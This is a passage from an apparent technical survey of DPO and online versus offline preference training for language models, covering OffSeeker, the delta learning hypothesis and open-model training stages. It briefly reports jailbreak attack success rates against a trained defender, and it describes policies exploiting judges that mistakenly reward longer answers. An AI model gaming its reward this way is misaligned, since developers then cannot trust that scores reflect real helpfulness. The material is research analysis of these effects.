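The trained defender also resisted attacks designed against it. PAIR, a method that uses a language model to refine its attacks, succeeded 7.2% of the time, down from 45.0%.

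When the attacker did not improve during training, the defender ended up noticeably weaker on WildJailbreak and DAN, but hardly weaker on HarmBench. That attacker still wrote new prompts, so this comparison measures the value of attacks that adapt. The experiment did not include a defender trained on one fixed set of attacks, which might have done worse still.

The last row shows that fresher samples are not always better. The full method generates prompts and answers with a running average of recent weights. Using only the latest weights made the defender much less safe, possibly because it adjusted too much to recent changes. The older samples seem to have steadied training here, although fully online DPO worked well in the Meta study.

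The judge also made a large difference, but the evidence conflicts on whether it should compare responses in pairs or score them separately. Paulus and colleagues got safer models from pairwise comparisons than from separate scores, which they found easier to exploit. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's scores agreed with people more than its pairwise choices did. Their method, which uses the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning, outperformed online AI feedback. The better format may depend on the task and the judge, so a developer would have to test both.

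### Computation, exploited judges and lost variety

Generating responses takes extra hardware. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 processors for each online run and 8 for each offline one. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and 8 for generating text, and Paulus and colleagues used 8 for each. Semi-online training reduces waiting, since all the responses needed before the next refresh can be generated in parallel while the policy trains. This saves more time when refreshes are further apart, and should matter most for large models, which generate text slowly.

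Frequent refreshing also gives the policy more chances to learn behaviour that the judge mistakenly rewards. Length is the usual example. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, online DPO produced much longer summaries than the other methods, although raters still preferred its summaries to others of the same length. In the Meta study, chat responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the team used a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints.

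Online training on chat alone also weakened other abilities. The Llama model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while its AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 32.0 to 62.8. The 70-billion-parameter version without this training scores only 43.5 on AlpacaEval but solves 67.2% of the Math500 problems. The chat scores probably reflect a style that judges like as well as more helpful answers. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided the loss in accuracy, and the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

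An answer checker is harder to fool, but training against one can make a policy repetitive. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when the model nearly always picks the same token. In mathematics, entropy fell substantially in every run that refreshed the responses, including GRPO. Measured entropy stayed steady in the offline run, but only because the starting model wrote the responses used for the measurement. The offline policy may therefore have lost variety unnoticed. Adding a term that rewards entropy did not reliably prevent the fall. The decline was smaller in chat.

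The choice of reference model also affects variety. Kim and colleagues warn against replacing it with the latest policy after each round, because each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the best response has a probability of 0.53 after one round and 0.93 after three. REBEL, a related method that replaces its reference model this way, peaked at 43.8 on AlpacaEval after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five.

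Yet in the Meta study's mathematics runs, keeping the original reference model made training less stable. Short answers were more often correct at the start, and the policy sometimes kept shortening its answers until its accuracy collapsed. Updating the reference model along with the copy that writes the responses prevented this. Concentrating on a few answers may do less harm in mathematics, where most alternatives are wrong, than in chat, where a user may want several good ones.

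## Where a fixed dataset is enough

Generating fresh responses takes the most resources when each one is a long task. A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web and reading pages, often over ten or more steps. Training one online can require a thousand such attempts for a single update. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent without any online stage.

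### A research agent trained offline

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 33,000 successful research sessions, mostly by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. The team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. Finally, they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The pairs were therefore on-policy at the first update, as the original DPO paper recommends, and the team never refreshed them.

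The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, alongside WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose developers did use online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
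| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, and each agent leads on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also beats the online-trained WebSailor-32B on both BrowseComp tests, though not on GAIA or XBench.

These agents differ in their data and starting models, so the gain from each agent's last training stage is a more informative comparison. Online training raised WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA and from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, far more than DPO added to OffSeeker. But online training raised DeepDive-9B's score on XBench by only 3 points and slightly lowered its score on BrowseComp-ZH. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model to measure its cost, but they do not report a full comparison with DPO from the same starting point. Their results show that offline training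 can produce a good agent, but they do not rule out that online training would have improved it.

Training on a fixed dataset also saves money on web searches. Fifty GRPO updates used about $350 of searches and took 20 to 30 minutes each. Zhou and colleagues estimate that WebExplorer's full run cost more than $2,918 in searches and put OffSeeker's cost at zero, but that zero excludes the searches the model made to produce the preference pairs. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 attempts. If each attempt made about 11 searches, at the team's price of $1 per thousand, the searches would have cost roughly $230. The clearer saving comes from reuse, because anyone can train on the existing attempts again with different settings, without paying for more searches or depending on what the web contains that day.

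OffSeeker's training data mainly covers web search, and some questions need more text than its 128,000-token context can hold. The gains also varied with model size. A 4-billion-parameter version gained 5.9 points from DPO on GAIA but only 0.4 on BrowseComp-ZH.

### How two weak answers can teach a stronger model

OffSeeker's preferred attempts came from the model being trained. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead use pairs in which both answers come from weaker models. They propose that learning from a consistent difference in quality, or delta, can improve a model even when imitating the better answer would make it worse.

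One experiment used the UltraFeedback preference data with every answer by a strong model removed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining preferred answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the score to 64.5.

In a simpler experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two increased it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned from the pairs to add headings without learning when it had enough.

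A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain both results. Suppose preferred answers come from a distribution πw and dispreferred ones from πl, drawn independently for each prompt. The DPO loss is then lowest when

π(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) × (πw(y|x)/πl(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose a question has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong. The starting model answers correctly 80% of the time, the source of the preferred answers 70% and the source of the dispreferred ones 60%. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of the right answer by 0.7/0.6 and that of the wrong answer by 0.3/0.4. After normalising, the trained model is right 86% of the time. Training it to imitate the preferred answers would have lowered its accuracy towards 70%. Anything the two sources do equally often, including making the same mistakes, cancels out in the ratio.

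Geng and colleagues prove a related result for simple linear classifiers. If the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs can improve it, provided the data have more than 2,000 dimensions. But when the teachers' mistakes are unrelated, the student's accuracy in this example peaks at only about 80.2%, and further training lowers it. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels and the student can reach about 87%. This would favour pairs of models from the same family, which the team used for language models.

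For their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues started from the supervised version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The original preference data used answers from a pool of models, some with around 70 billion parameters, and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. The researchers instead used answers from two small models and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred.

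| Preference pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

These models are weak on average, but their scores vary widely between subjects. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the supervised Tülu model's 31.2, so the Tülu model's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better model. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, gives better evidence for the hypothesis. The Qwen model scores only 64.0 on it, but training on its answers raised the Tülu model's score from 71.3 to 78.6.

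### How good the preferred answers must be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to separate the effect of the difference between answers from the effect of their quality. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers came from a model as good as the one being trained, better answers added little.

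*What Matters in Data for DPO?* found instead that the quality of the preferred response mattered more than that of the dispreferred one in its experiments. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the experiments varied one side of the pair at a time. With the worst response always dispreferred, improving the preferred response from second-worst to best raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always preferred, replacing the worst response with the second-best lowered the score only from 36.5 to 33.6. In another test, which kept the preferred responses identical, widening the gap between the two responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

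The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. On GSM8K, the same improvement in preferred responses raised the score by only about 1 point, and Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests of this sort. Training on even the pairs with the poorest preferred responses doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval score of 12.7. Both studies found that mediocre preferred responses can help, but better ones seem to matter more for chat.

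The formula suggests another reason. If the dispreferred answers look like the starting model's own and β = 1, the optimal model writes exactly like the source of the preferred answers, so its quality is limited by theirs. This limit doesn't apply when the starting model is better than both sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested a related case by keeping the best answers as the preferred ones and sampling the dispreferred ones from the current policy. This scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, only slightly above the 35.8 from fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

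*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected solutions to mathematics problems, using solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to train one with 8 billion. Every combination raised the score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Pairs of two wrong answers helped, perhaps because one contained better reasoning. But pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one helped too, so some of the gain may have had little to do with quality. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues on general tasks, however, reversing the preferences made the model worse.

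### When the difference is mostly style

The formula amplifies any difference between the two sources, wanted or not. In the example above, with β = 1, the difference in accuracy multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.6. Suppose the better model also uses bullet points in 60% of its answers and the other model in 20%. Training then multiplies the odds of bullet points by 6, so the model learns to use bullet points faster than it learns the mathematics.

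Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found evidence of this problem. The original preference data for OLMo 2 1B contained answers from many models, judged by a language model. They replaced these with answers from a single pair of models and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on the original data raised the supervised model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a single pair than with the original data.

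The policies fit the single-pair data more easily, ranking its pairs about 27% more accurately than the original ones, but without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Length was one possible shortcut, since the preferred answer was longer in 82% of the pairs from two Qwen3 models, compared with 55% of the original pairs. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such length bias but still gave poor results. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and heading marks, could usually identify the preferred answer to a GSM8K problem, and for another pair of models it could do so perfectly.

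More examples from the same two models would not solve this, because the same stylistic differences would remain. Using more models should help, since a given style would then appear in both the preferred and the rejected responses. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B, but hardly changed for Mistral 7B. All these gains were still well below those from the original judged data. The team did not remove the stylistic differences directly, so the evidence that these differences caused the failure is indirect.

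It is unclear why single pairs worked for Geng and colleagues. Training OLMo 2 7B on their pairs also worked about as well as training it on the original preference data, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8, so the model family is probably not the reason. The 1-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to learn much more than style from the better answers.

Geng and colleagues found that DPO could fail when both answers in a pair were much better than the student model's own. Training a Tülu model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse than it was before DPO. Both answers became less likely during training, and the team suspects that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

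Model size can also be a poor guide to what a model will learn from a preference pair. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter search agent over those of its 3-billion-parameter counterpart lowered its score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests this happened because the two agents had trained on tasks of different difficulty and learned different skills, so the larger one was not simply a better version of the smaller.

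### Preference stages in open models

Several developers of open models publish their preference data and the scores after each training stage. The table gives average benchmark scores for three of their models. The average for Tülu 3 uses different benchmarks from the other two.

| Model | Source of the answers | Before DPO | After DPO | Training that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | A pool of models, judged by GPT-4o | 57.2 | 63.0 | Reinforcement learning |
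| Olmo 3 7B Think (2025) | Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 69.3 | 69.8 | Reinforcement learning, to 72.0 |
| Instella-MoE Think (2026) | The same pairs as Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 72.7 | Reinforcement learning and distillation, to 73.2 |

All three used DPO on a set of pairs that stayed fixed throughout the DPO stage. The answers in those pairs came mostly or entirely from other models. In each case DPO prepared the model for online training and did not replace that training. The three successes are not all independent, because Instella-MoE reused Olmo 3's data, and they are not evidence about companies that keep their methods private.

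The most recent of the three also shows that the preference pairs may not be the cause when DPO fails. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small networks called experts. At first, the DPO-trained model was worse than the supervised model. The team traced the problem to two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the experts. With these switched on, DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. Switching them off cut this to 5%, and DPO then improved the model.

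Both models trained on these pairs became worse at following instructions, which their average scores don't show. DPO lowered Olmo 3's IFEval score from 81.9 to 77.3 and Instella-MoE's from 81.5 to 77.1. Reinforcement learning on instruction-following tasks raised Instella-MoE's score to 84.1, but its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems fell from 73.2 to 65.2. The Instella-MoE team therefore returned to the DPO model and trained it on its own new responses. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored the responses to instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the DPO model scored the rest. This kept most of the IFEval gain, at 83.7, and restored the mathematics score to 73.4.

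Data from a single pair of models may be particularly poor at teaching models to follow instructions. When Curci and colleagues used nine models instead of two, some of the largest gains were on IFEval, up to 9.1 points. But data from the small Qwen pair improved the Tülu model's score on the same test, so not every pair has this weakness.

### What the successes have in common

In the successful cases, supervised fine-tuning had already made the model reasonably good at the task, and the preference stage added a few points. The pairs also differed in something the developers wanted, and style alone probably did not reveal the preferred answer. OffSeeker meets this last condition well because the same model wrote both attempts. A judge might still favour longer or tidier attempts, but the policy cannot lower its loss just by distinguishing one model's writing from another's. Tülu 3's pool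 of models also makes authorship a less reliable cue, since the same model's answer can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another.

The single pairs that failed for Curci and colleagues did differ in average quality, but they did not pass the style test. A developer could run this test before training by checking how well a simple classifier picks the preferred answers from their length and formatting.

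The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues passes the test more easily, because one model wrote both responses in each pair there too. Yet DPO made Llama refuse far less often. Most of the pairs compared two refusals, so they contained little information about whether to refuse. Using one model to write both responses is therefore not enough if the pairs do not differ in the behaviour the developer cares about.

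Xu and colleagues' programming experiment is harder to explain in this way. Whether a program works is exactly the difference a developer wants to teach, yet DPO on recorded programs left the model unable to solve any CodeContests problems. Those programs probably resembled the model's own writing much less than OffSeeker's attempts did, which fits the earlier finding that responses near the starting model work better. But Geng and colleagues also used other models' answers and succeeded, so distance from the starting model cannot by itself predict which fixed datasets will fail.
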